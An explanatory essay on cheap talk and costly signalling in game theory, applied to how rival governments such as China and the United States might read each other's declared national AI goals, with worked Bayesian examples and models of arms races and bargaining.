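# Cheap talk and declared national AI goals as evidence of intent

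## What costless statements are and why rivals read them

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Both are declaratory goals, or aims that a government states in public. China and the United States are each other's main competitors in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials on each side have to decide what, if anything, these statements tell them about the other. A government can announce a large aim with little effort or expense, whether or not it seriously wants to reach it. Economists and political scientists call such statements cheap talk and have studied the problem of interpreting them for decades, mostly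 with job applicants, firms and armed crises in mind.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the term as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, had already used the same three words for talk between firms that were considering entering a market. A message is costless if sending it does not in itself change what the sender gains or loses. It is nonbinding if the sender remains free to act differently afterwards, and nonverifiable if listeners cannot check it when they receive it. A claim to want world leadership in 2030 is nonverifiable because others cannot observe what the sender wants, whereas they can check a claim to own 200 missiles if a satellite can count them.

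A statement that costs nothing to make can still lead to consequences that harm the speaker. Farrell and Rabin attribute much of the scorn for cheap talk to a verbal confusion about this. Words do not affect payoffs directly, but people respond to them, and those responses do affect payoffs. The political scientist Robert Trager illustrates the distinction in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010). A message that costs the sender $100 to send is a costly signal if the listener infers something from the sender's willingness to pay. A message that is free to send but leads the listener to take $100 from the sender is cheap talk, even though the sender loses the same amount. An American speech about AI dominance therefore remains cheap talk even if Beijing reacts by spending more on its own programme, because the cost comes from the reaction rather than from making the speech.

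A costly signal is an act or pledge with a burden that a sender with different aims would be less willing to bear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which studies how the United States might reassure rivals about its future AI systems, Patell and Guest (2026) give the example of mobilising troops in a crisis. Mobilisation is expensive, so a government that cared little about the dispute would hesitate to order it. Unlike a speech, it also leaves the country better placed if war comes. The signal need not burden an honest sender, because, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, what matters is the burden on a dishonest sender, whose goals differ from the ones it displays.

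Spending money does not always send a signal, either. Trager notes that arms spending generally reveals nothing about a state's resolve, its willingness to fight or accept losses to get its way, unless the sum is large relative to what the issue could be worth. Patell and Guest see a related problem with AI. If a decisive lead would be valuable enough, an aggressive government might accept almost any loss now to look restrained while it waits.

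Real declarations are rarely pure cheap talk. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the Chinese plan, point out that officials spend political capital on drafting such a document and that considerable resources follow. A rival can weigh both as actions. The plan's statement about 2030 is still cheap talk, and an analyst who finds it more credible because of the budget has mixed up two kinds of evidence.

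### Capability, goal and intention

A statement could be evidence of a rival's capabilities, goals or intentions, but everyday talk about "intentions" tends to confuse the three. A capability is something a state can do, which in AI depends on its chips, data centres, engineers and models. A goal is an outcome the state wants. An intention is a course of action it plans to take, including what it is prepared to do to others along the way. A government may want to lead in AI without having a workable plan for getting there, or it may have a plan and the means but no intention of using its lead against anyone.

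A declared goal is most directly evidence that a government has that goal. It is poor evidence of capability, and China's State Council conceded in the same document that the country lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips. To infer intention from a declared goal, a rival must also assume that the government will act on what it professes to want, and by particular means. Unlike a slogan, deadlines, funding and a named office in charge narrow the range of likely means.

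A rival may most fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", one state's use of an AI advantage to undermine another state's survival. Neither the Chinese nor the American declaration announces that purpose, although "dominance" is closer to it than "innovation center". Aiming to lead in AI research and industry is also different from aiming to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, whatever its plans for industry.

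Game theorists call a state's private aims or preferences, which a rival cannot observe directly, its type. The simplest models allow two types, such as a state that seeks dominance and one that does not. Yoder distinguishes the content of a state's goals, which is how far its preferred outcome lies from its rival's, from their intensity, which is how badly it wants that outcome. A government might want a great deal but care little about getting it, or want something small and be ready to fight for it. A rival that hears a pledge to dominate AI still has to guess at both content and intensity.

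Most formal models also assume that a state's type does not change. Patell and Guest call this unrealistic, because officials leave office and those who stay can change their minds. They add that great power might change what a government wants. A sentence from 2017 is at best evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted then, and a rival may worry more about what they or their successors will want in 2030.

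### Why rivals read words at all

Rivals read each other's statements about AI partly because it is hard to judge intent from what the other side builds. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Private companies also do much of the building. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, asked in 2023 how policymakers can "credibly reveal and assess intentions" in AI, and noted that companies' motives may diverge from those of their home state. A new data centre may therefore reflect a firm's hopes of profit more than a government's ambitions, whereas an official declaration comes from the government itself.

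Governments also use such declarations at home. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* describes how official documents and speeches can clarify the Communist Party's priorities and coordinate action across the party and the state. Its example is Xi Jinping's report to the October 2017 Party Congress, which set targets up to the middle of the century, including that China should be a "global leader in innovation" by 2035. Planners in ministries and provinces work from texts like this, so foreign analysts who read them are partly reading a government's instructions to its own staff.

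A government that dismisses a rival's sincere bid for dominance may lose years in which it could have responded, while one that sees a bid where there is none may help create the contest it feared. The second error feeds a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another feel less safe. Yoder describes the result as conflict between states whose goals were compatible all along, caused by misplaced distrust.

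With AI, a government that worries about falling behind could declare that it will lead the world. Its rival could take the declaration as a bid for dominance and expand its own programme. The first government would then treat the expansion as proof that its worry was justified, and expand in turn. Rendall and colleagues fear something close to this. They quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argue that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. Patell and Guest consider a worse outcome, in which a government strikes first to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that such an advantage is technically certain, but a government that believes in it could still strike.

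### How far a statement should move a belief

Probability theory gives a rule for weighing a statement without accepting it outright or discarding it. A rival starts with some odds that the other government has a particular aim. On hearing the statement, it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the statement is from a state with that aim than from a state with another.

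Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a government seeks dominance in AI, and the government then announces that it will lead the world. (All figures here are invented.) Of 100 governments like this one, 30 seek dominance and 70 do not. If 90% of the dominance-seekers and 80% of the others would make the announcement, that is 27 governments from the first group and 56 from the second. Of these 83 governments, 27 seek dominance, or about 33%, so the rival has reason to raise its estimate by roughly three percentage points.

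If instead only 30% of the other governments (21 of the 70) would make the announcement, then 27 of the 48 governments that make it are dominance-seekers, and the rival's estimate rises to about 56%. The wording of the announcement and the behaviour of the dominance-seekers are the same in both cases. The rival's initial odds were 3 to 7. A likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1, barely changes those odds, while a ratio of 90/30, or 3, raises them to 9 to 7.

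| Dominance-seekers who would say it | Other states that would say it | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing it (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 30% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 35% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 44% |
| 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.0 | 79% |

A declaration's value as evidence depends on how often a state without the aim would make the same one. Even if every state seeking dominance would make the announcement, the estimated probability that a rival seeks dominance would reach only 35% if 80% of other states would make it too. A promise to lead the world fits the theory that a rival seeks dominance, but it may fit several more ordinary theories equally well, so checking it against the first theory alone can mislead. Yoder gives the same test in words, describing a credible signal as one that honest types are more likely to send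 than dishonest ones.

Both declarations can also be explained by motives other than dominance. Creemers and colleagues trace some phrases in the Chinese plan to the need to soothe feelings within a complex bureaucracy, and much of its drive to a science ministry that was losing influence. They also stress domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, that would make AI attractive even to a government that did not seek dominance. On the American side, Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors when arguing against regulation. Talk of winning is useful in that argument whether or not a president seeks dominance. Such motives raise the share of states not seeking dominance that would still make these declarations, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

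When nearly every government makes the announcement, silence is more informative. With the 90% and 80% figures, 17 of the 100 governments would say nothing, and only 3 of those would be dominance-seekers. Silence would therefore cut the rival's estimate from 30% to about 18%, a much larger change than the announcement produces.

For a real government, analysts have to judge these percentages from institutions, incentives and past conduct, because there are too few comparable cases to count. Officials who agree on how to weigh a statement can still disagree about the country if they start from different estimates. With a likelihood ratio of 3, an official who began at 5% would end at about 14%, while a colleague who began at 30% would end at about 56%.

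### Ignore the words, believe them, or ask about conditions

One view is that a rival should ignore what a state says. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist whom Trager quotes, wrote that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary", and a state that wished to mislead could choose its words to do so. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) extends the doubt to behaviour. Four other scholars replied to that claim in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

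Others hold that a rival should believe a government's declared goals. A government needs its officials, companies and investors to work toward the same goals, and it can hardly coordinate them while hiding its real aims from them. On this view, a published plan is close to a working document, and a foreign government that dismisses it as rhetoric is ignoring the best evidence it has.

The remaining position is that statements are informative only under certain conditions. Farrell and Rabin argue that sensible listeners start from a statement's ordinary meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?", rather than trusting or distrusting everything they hear. Trager argues that even adversaries can learn from costless statements if being believed would provoke a reaction that a less committed state would rather avoid.

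## The basic theory of cheap talk

Schelling noted in 1960 that talk works differently between partners who want the same outcome than between outright opponents. Rival governments mostly fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such middle cases. In the model, talk can inform a listener whose interests differ from the speaker's, up to a limit that depends on how far those interests differ. Researchers have since applied the model to legislative debates, credit ratings and central bank announcements, according to a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017).

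### A speaker, a listener and a bias

The speaker knows a number t between 0 and 1, called its type. It sends a message that doesn't itself affect either side's payoff, the listener picks an action a, and the game ends. The listener wants a to equal t, while the speaker wants a to equal t + b, where b is a fixed bias that both sides know.

The sentence "we will lead the world in AI by 2030" fits this set-up if t measures how committed a government is to leading. The scale runs from 0, for a government with no interest in the lead, to 1, for one that would put it above almost everything else. The action could be how much a rival concedes in negotiations over chips or technical standards. The rival wants to concede only as much as the government's real commitment warrants. A government with a bias of 0.1 wants the rival to think it slightly more committed than it is.

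Complete honesty cannot last between these two. If the rival took precise claims at face value, a government at 0.5 would claim 0.6. If the rival learned to subtract 0.1, the government would claim 0.7 instead. Farrell and Rabin point out that this does not prove that talk between them is worthless, because a message can have meaning without being precise.

Suppose the rival recognises only two messages, "low" and "high", and responds to them with actions of 0.15 and 0.65. A government at 0.2 would like an action of 0.3. If it says "low", the action is 0.15 lower than it wants, and if it says "high", the action is 0.35 too high, so it tells the truth. Vague messages can be credible even when precise ones can't, because the only exaggerations left are large ones, which a mildly biased speaker does not want to make.

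Honesty is also easier when the possible values of t are far apart. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky 2024) gives an example in which t can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a speaker at 0 would pretend to be at 1/4, because the lie leads to an action 1/16 away from what the speaker wants, while the truth leads to one 3/16 away. If the bias were below 1/8, the same lie would lead to an action further from what the speaker wants than the truth would, and all four types could be honest.

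### How many messages can survive

Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the range of types divides into intervals, and the speaker in effect reveals only which interval it is in. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, from which neither side gains by departing alone.) Their theorem that such equilibria exist was right, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

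The simplest version assumes that all values of t are equally likely and that each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the one it wanted. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, go through the derivation, which takes four steps:

1. A listener who learns only that t lies in a certain interval does best to act at its midpoint.
2. A speaker exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two resulting actions, since otherwise speakers just beside it would switch messages. Its preferred action, b above the border, therefore lies halfway between them.
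3. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one length M, the two actions lie L/2 below the border and M/2 above it. The point halfway between them is (M − L)/4 above the border. Setting this equal to b gives M = L + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.
4. With N intervals, the lengths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on must add up to 1, which gives NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. The shortest interval, L, can be positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

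With b = 0.1, two messages give 0.4, below the limit of 1, and three give 1.2, above it, so at most two messages are possible. If L is the length of the lower interval, solving 2L + 0.4 = 1 puts the split at 0.3. The listener then chooses 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one. A government exactly at 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Once b reaches 0.25, two messages are no longer possible and talk conveys no information.

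| Bias b | Most messages possible | Where the range splits | Listener's actions | Fall in listener's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nowhere | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |

The last column compares each case with one in which the listener hears nothing and always chooses an action of 0.5. Even a bias of 0.01 allows only seven messages.

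The intervals are unequal because the speaker wants to overstate t. With b = 0.1, "low" narrows t to an interval 0.3 wide and "high" to one 0.7 wide, so an admission of weak commitment is more informative than a claim of strong commitment.

To apply this to the 2030 sentence, an analyst first has to work out what the government wants its rival to do. The government gains from looking more committed than it is if it wants concessions, but from looking less committed if it expects the rival to respond with export controls or a larger programme of its own. In the second case, the sign of b changes, so b is −0.1. The split moves to 0.7, and only governments in the top 30% of the range call themselves "high".

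Hearing "high" is much stronger evidence of commitment when it comes from a government that had a reason not to say it. Suppose the rival is worried about governments with t above 0.8, which make up 20% of the total. If it hears "high" from a government that wants to exaggerate, the probability that it faces one of them rises to 20/70, or about 29%. If it hears "high" from a government that would rather play its commitment down, the probability rises to 20/30, or about 67%. The likelihood ratios are 1.6 and 8, respectively.

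Nobody can measure b, the divergence between Washington's and Beijing's interests, so an analyst can at best rank issues by how large b is likely to be. Both governments would lose from a serious AI accident, but only one can hold the lead, so the model allows more informative talk about accidents than about leadership.

The year 2030 may also be less informative to a rival than it appears. If only two messages can remain distinct in equilibrium, "by 2030", "by 2035" and "as soon as possible" may all mean "high", in which case the rival learns nothing from the choice between them.

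### Why babbling is always possible

A babbling equilibrium is an outcome in which messages are unrelated to the truth and the listener rightly ignores them. If a rival ignores everything a government says about AI, the government has no reason to tell that rival the truth, and as long as its statements are unrelated to the truth, the rival is right to ignore them. Sobel points out in *Signaling Games* (2007) that this can happen even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

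In an informative equilibrium, different types send different messages, and the listener learns something from them. With a bias of 0.1, the model allows both the two-message equilibrium and a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener chooses 0.5 whatever message it receives. The condition on 2N(N − 1)b therefore limits how much information messages can convey, but does not guarantee that they convey any.

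In models of costly signals, theorists rule out implausible equilibria mainly by restricting what a listener may conclude from an unexpected message. Blume and colleagues explain why these methods fail for cheap talk. Any equilibrium outcome of a cheap talk game can also arise in an equilibrium where speakers use every available message some of the time, so no message is unexpected.

There are other reasons to doubt that real speakers and listeners babble. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd when two people share a language and neither has a reason to lie, because the listener must treat a plain and credible statement as noise. Both sides also do better on average without babbling. In the version with squared losses, the speaker's average loss equals the listener's plus b squared, so whatever reduces the listener's error also helps the speaker.

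Wolitzky presents a more formal test, which Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. An equilibrium fails the test if the speaker with the lowest type would gain by revealing that type, if it could. With b = 0.1, a speaker at 0 wants an action of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, while revealing its type would give it 0, which is closer, so the babbling equilibrium fails. The two-message equilibrium passes because it gives the speaker 0.15, which is closer still. The formal case for the test relies on further assumptions, such as a small chance that the speaker is simply honest and the listener simply credulous. Jain and Roy assume that the most informative equilibrium prevails, but concede that they cannot rule out babbling and that their results would fail if it occurred.

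The most informative equilibrium is not always the most plausible one. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, a worker knows which of two tasks is worth doing. An employer who didn't know would hire her as a well-paid manager, while one who did would pay her less to do the task. She can reveal the answer in equilibrium, but only if the employer interprets even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. In practice she would keep quiet and take the better job. A government that benefits from a rival's uncertainty about its AI plans has a similar reason to stay silent.

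Theory alone cannot establish whether "we will lead the world in AI by 2030" is informative. An analyst needs evidence about how this speaker and this listener use words, such as whether governments that made similar claims later behaved differently from governments that made no such claims.

### Two tests for a stated plan

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker reports a fact about itself. A declared goal such as "We will lead" also announces a plan, which the speaker can still change. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to do what it said.

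In their example of a message that passes both, a woman and her colleague want to eat together, and she tells him which restaurant she is going to. If she is going there, she wants him to know, and if she is going somewhere else, she does not want him to turn up at the wrong place. Once she thinks he believes her, it is in her interest to go there.

A promise to work hard on a joint project can fail both tests. Suppose two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the hard worker gets 5. Each partner wants the other to work hard whatever she plans to do, so her promise is not self-signalling. She also earns more by slacking whether or not the other believes her, so it is not self-committing.

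Whether the 2030 sentence is self-signalling or self-committing depends on what the rival would do if it believed the sentence. If the rival would give up and scale back its own programme, even a half-hearted government would like to be believed, so the sentence is not self-signalling. It could still be self-committing, because the lead would be easier to win against a weaker competitor. If the rival would speed up instead, a determined government might well prefer not to be believed, in which case the sentence is again not self-signalling.

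The sentence is self-signalling only if a determined government would welcome the rival's response and a half-hearted government would not. Hard bargaining over AI might be such a response, if it brought demands as well as concessions and was worth the trouble only to a government that cared a great deal about the outcome.

A further difficulty arises when both governments declare that they will lead the world. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Either could settle the matter by announcing a destination. If they announce different ones, each statement is credible by itself, but together they fail to coordinate the couple's plans. Two declarations of world leadership conflict in the same way, and the governments' situation may be worse than the couple's because each may prefer competing to following.

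### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a message can be self-committing and still convey no information. His example was a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which they can catch only together, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. Farrell and Rabin name the hunters Artemis and Calliope. The first number in each cell is Artemis's payoff and the second is Calliope's.

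| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. So she would make the same promise whatever she planned.

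Calliope gets 0 if she hunts stag alone and at least 7 if she hunts rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will too. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument strong but suspect that talk would still do a lot to help the hunters coordinate. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of events matters. If Artemis chooses her action before she speaks, she has every reason to promise to hunt the stag whatever she has chosen, and Aumann's argument is compelling. If she makes the promise before choosing, she may expect Calliope to believe her, and then hunting the stag is her own best choice. Charness's laboratory results broadly fit this distinction. Another reply to Aumann is a later arms race model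 in which each side is uncertain about the other's preferences.

The objection applies most directly to promises of restraint. Suppose a government adds to the 2030 sentence that its lead will threaten nobody. If the rival believes this and relaxes, a government with peaceful aims benefits, but so does one that intends to use its lead against the rival. Both would make this promise, so the rival learns little from it. Farrell's point about timing suggests that the promise might still help if officials have not yet decided how they would use a lead, because the rival's reaction could influence that decision.

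### What the basic model leaves out

Crawford and Sobel's model has one speaker, one listener, one issue and no later meetings, whereas China and the United States deal with each other on many issues and will still be doing so after 2030.

Cheap talk can be more informative when it covers more than one issue. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale and would praise either good, so praise for one good alone is uninformative. But the seller can credibly say which of the two is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a government that wants to look committed to every technology might still be believed when it ranks AI above quantum computing. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because they require the speaker to be indifferent between its messages,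 and a slight preference for one could make the messages uninformative.

More speakers can help too. If a listener can respond to contradictory claims from two informed speakers in a way that hurts both, the threat can keep both honest. Wolitzky cautions that such a response may not exist in practice. A rival that hears conflicting accounts from a ministry and an AI company can learn from the disagreement but may have no way to punish both.

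A public declaration also reaches voters, investors and allies, and what a speaker will honestly tell one audience can depend on who else is listening.

The game ends after one action, so the speaker in the model never suffers for misleading anyone. If a real government exaggerates its commitment, its rival may discount its next statement. This gives the government a reason to be honest that the model omits, but the reason is weak for a leader who expects to be out of office by the deadline.

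The model also assumes that the bias is fixed and known to both sides. Jain and Roy let the bias vary with public news. In their example, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much factory capacity to build, and good news about demand makes her want a larger expansion than headquarters does. If a study fully revealed future demand, she could credibly make five distinctions about local conditions after bad news but none after good news, even though she knows just as much about them in both cases. By the same logic, a breakthrough that made an AI lead look more valuable could widen the gap between what two governments want. A rival would then learn less from a declaration repeated after the breakthrough than it had from the original.

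## Models of costless messages between rival states

In Crawford and Sobel's model, only the speaker has a secret and only the listener acts. Rival governments, by contrast, each keep their aims private, and each can build weapons, change alliances or attack. Political scientists and economists who model such contests disagree about the effect of costless messages, which change nothing in some models and can prevent an arms race in others. If talk can prevent an arms race, the most dangerous governments have good reason to sound harmless.

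### The case for ignoring words

John Mearsheimer is the best-known advocate of offensive realism, the theory that great powers compete for power because no authority above them can protect them. Kenneth Waltz, an earlier theorist, thought that the lack of such an authority and the wish to survive were enough to explain the competition. In an interview for *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer argues that the theory also needs the assumption that states can never be certain about each other's intentions. Two states that wanted only to survive, and knew this about each other, would have little reason to compete.

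Rosato defends the same assumption with historical cases. *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) examines pairs of countries that supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, and finds that they remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and kept competing for security. Rosato expects the same of the United States and China. The book's chapter *Against Optimism* also rejects the idea that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one.

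A government can learn something about a rival's intent and still be far from certain. Suppose it starts with a 30% belief that its rival seeks dominance, then receives three clues, each twice as likely to appear if the rival does seek dominance as if it doesn't. If the clues are independent, its belief rises to 77%. If a single motive produced all three, such as a wish to impress voters, the second and third add almost nothing and its belief rises only to about 46%. Rosato's doubt about weak clues is therefore strongest when they share a source, as speeches and plans from one government usually do.

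Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a more precise reason for ignoring words. In its model, state A seizes a share of a disputed territory, and state B either accepts this or fights. Only B knows how costly a war would be for it. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would cost A the equivalent of 10% of the territory and B anywhere from 0% to 40%, with all values equally likely. A then does best to take 65%. B keeps 35% if it accepts, while war would give it 50% on average, minus its cost. B therefore fights if its cost is below 15%, so the risk of war is 37.5%.

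Suppose B can announce in advance what it would fight for. If some announcement led A to take less, B would make it whatever its true costs of war. A knows this, so it still takes 65%, and the risk of war stays at 37.5%. Fearon proves the result for every equilibrium in which A does not choose at random between demands. A's beliefs may vary a little with the announcement, but never enough to change its demand.

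Fearon's main example is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but Germany's leaders knew that Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, by contrast, hid how firmly he supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Fearon suggests, Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

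The result depends on how the two sides bargain. Trager's later chapter *The Scope of Demands* shows that a larger demand can reveal more resolve if both sides gain something from a peaceful compromise and the larger demand is less likely to succeed even when the other side believes the threat behind it. Under these conditions, a state that asks for more gives up a good chance of getting a smaller concession.

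In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait within 21 days. The United States insisted on seven, which was too little time for the Iraqi army to take its equipment. The United States could probably have had the slower withdrawal, so refusing it showed Iraq that it wanted to weaken the army as well as free Kuwait. Similarly, a government that says it will lead the world in AI reveals something only if it could have won something from its rival by saying it wanted to be among the leaders.

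### How a few aggressive states can start an arms race

Fearon's states are dividing something that both want. Two governments may also arm even though both would prefer that neither did, because each fears that the other will. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this version of the security dilemma. In the model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each has a cost of arming, c, that its rival cannot observe and that includes financial, political and moral costs.

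With invented numbers, the payoffs to one government are:

| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Government arms** | −c | 0.05 − c |
| **Government does not arm** | −1.2 | 0 |

Suppose a government's cost of arming, c, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The 5% of governments with a cost below 0.05 arm whatever their rivals do, because the advantage of being the only one armed exceeds the cost. The other 95% would rather that neither side armed, but each would arm if it were sure that its rival would.

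A government that thinks its rival will arm with probability p will arm if its own cost of arming is below 0.05(1 − p) + 1.2p. Every government knows that at least 5% will arm, and p = 0.05 gives a threshold of about 0.11, so at least 11% will arm. Every government can work that out too, and p = 0.11 gives a threshold of 0.17. Repeating this reasoning raises the share that arms from 17% to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. In the only equilibrium, every government arms, although 19 out of 20 would have preferred that nobody did.

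Baliga and Sjöström show that the fear spreads to everyone if the share of governments with costs below c, multiplied by the loss from staying unarmed while the rival arms, is at least c for every possible c. In the example, the product is 1.2c, so the condition holds. It fails if governments with low costs are rare enough. If the share with costs below c were c squared, only one government in 400 would have a cost below 0.05, and the same steps would stop with fewer than 0.3% of governments arming. Everyone arming would still be an equilibrium, but not the only one.

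The doubt also has to be mutual. If one side's cost of arming were public knowledge, the fear would not build, and both sides could usually avoid arming.

### Why the middle type sounds hawkish

Before deciding whether to arm, each government can send a costless message, "hawk" or "dove". An arrangement in which governments inclined to arm say "hawk" and the rest say "dove" fails, because a "hawk" message would prompt the rival to arm in self-defence, so governments planning to arm would say "dove" instead. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain under this arrangement, as it is without talk.

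They find another arrangement that does work. It sorts governments into three types according to their cost of arming, and with the numbers above it looks like this:

- Very tough governments, with costs below 0.21, say "dove" and then arm. They make up 21% of the total.
- Fairly tough governments, with costs between 0.21 and 0.36, say "hawk". They make up 15%.
- Normal governments, with costs above 0.36, say "dove" and mean it. They make up 64%.

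If both governments say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", normal governments hold back and very tough ones arm. The first result is the strangest. It is possible because governments that would arm no matter what never say "hawk", so each side knows that its rival is willing to hold back in return.

The table below shows why no type wants to switch. Each row gives what a government of one type can expect from each of its three options, with the best in bold.

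| Type (cost of arming) | Say "hawk" | Say "dove", then arm | Say "dove" and hold back if the rival says "dove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (0.1) | −0.08 | **−0.07** | −0.27 |
| Fairly tough (0.3) | **−0.25** | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Normal (0.7) | −0.59 | −0.67 | **−0.36** |

A very tough government will arm anyway, and it says "dove" because that makes its rival more likely to stay unarmed. A normal government also says "dove", because it finds arming so expensive that it would rather risk an occasional betrayal than repeated arms races. The fairly tough government cares most about matching its rival. It would hate to be the only one unarmed, but it would also rather not pay for weapons it doesn't need. It says "hawk" because it then always knows what the rival will do.

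Without talk, each of these governments would arm and lose the full cost of doing so (0.1, 0.3 or 0.7), so talk leaves all three better off. How much talk reduces the danger depends on how much a government gains by arming when its rival does not.

| Gain from arming alone | Both arm, without talk | Both arm, with talk | Only one arms, with talk | Neither arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 30% | 27% | 43% |
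| 0.01 | 100% | 12% | 24% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 3% | 12% | 85% |

The risk of an arms race falls close to zero only when a government gains almost nothing from being the only one armed. Even then, some normal governments trust a self-declared "dove" that is in fact bound to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that no equilibrium with talk can avoid this entirely, because a government that is bound to arm will never say so.

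In this equilibrium, hearing "dove" should unexpectedly raise a listener's belief that its rival is very tough. At a gain of 0.05, this belief starts at 21%. It rises to about 25% if the listener hears "dove" and falls to zero if it hears "hawk".

Baliga and Sjöström offer a historical case for each type. In 1912 Britain sincerely sought to end its naval race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, which Germany rejected. Hitler was an insincere dove who in 1935 signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of Britain's and did not intend to respect it. Ronald Reagan was the hawk. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the types but do not test the model, because Baliga and Sjöström chose them knowing how each ended.

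The model has other equilibria. In one, the two governments ignore each other's messages and both arm. In a second informative equilibrium, they avoid arming only about half the time, even when the gain from arming alone is tiny. The whole argument assumes that this gain is small. If striking or building first brings a large advantage, arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, and Baliga and Sjöström say their results about talk no longer apply.

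### When both sides doubt the technology

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government is unsure what its rival wants. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study governments that are unsure whether current military technology favours attackers or defenders, which affects them both. If it favours defenders, the two are in a stag hunt and would both be content to hold back. If it favours attackers, each does better by arming, whatever the other does.

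Suppose two governments face the hunters' payoffs from Aumann's example, with holding back in place of hunting stag and arming in place of hunting rabbits. Each should then hold back only if it is at least 7/8 sure that its rival will. Suppose also that each government has its own numerical reading of the technology, with a number above zero meaning that defenders have the advantage. Each knows that the other's reading is within one point of its own, with all values in that range equally likely.

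A government with a reading below −1 is certain that attackers have the advantage, so it arms. To be 7/8 sure that its rival's reading is above −1, a government needs a reading of at least −0.25, so governments below −0.25 arm as well. Repeating the argument with −0.25 in place of −1 raises the required reading to 0.5, then 1.25, then 2, and so on without end. Even a government with a reading of 50 therefore arms. It is certain that defenders have the advantage and that its rival knows this, but it is no longer certain after enough repetitions of "they know that we know".

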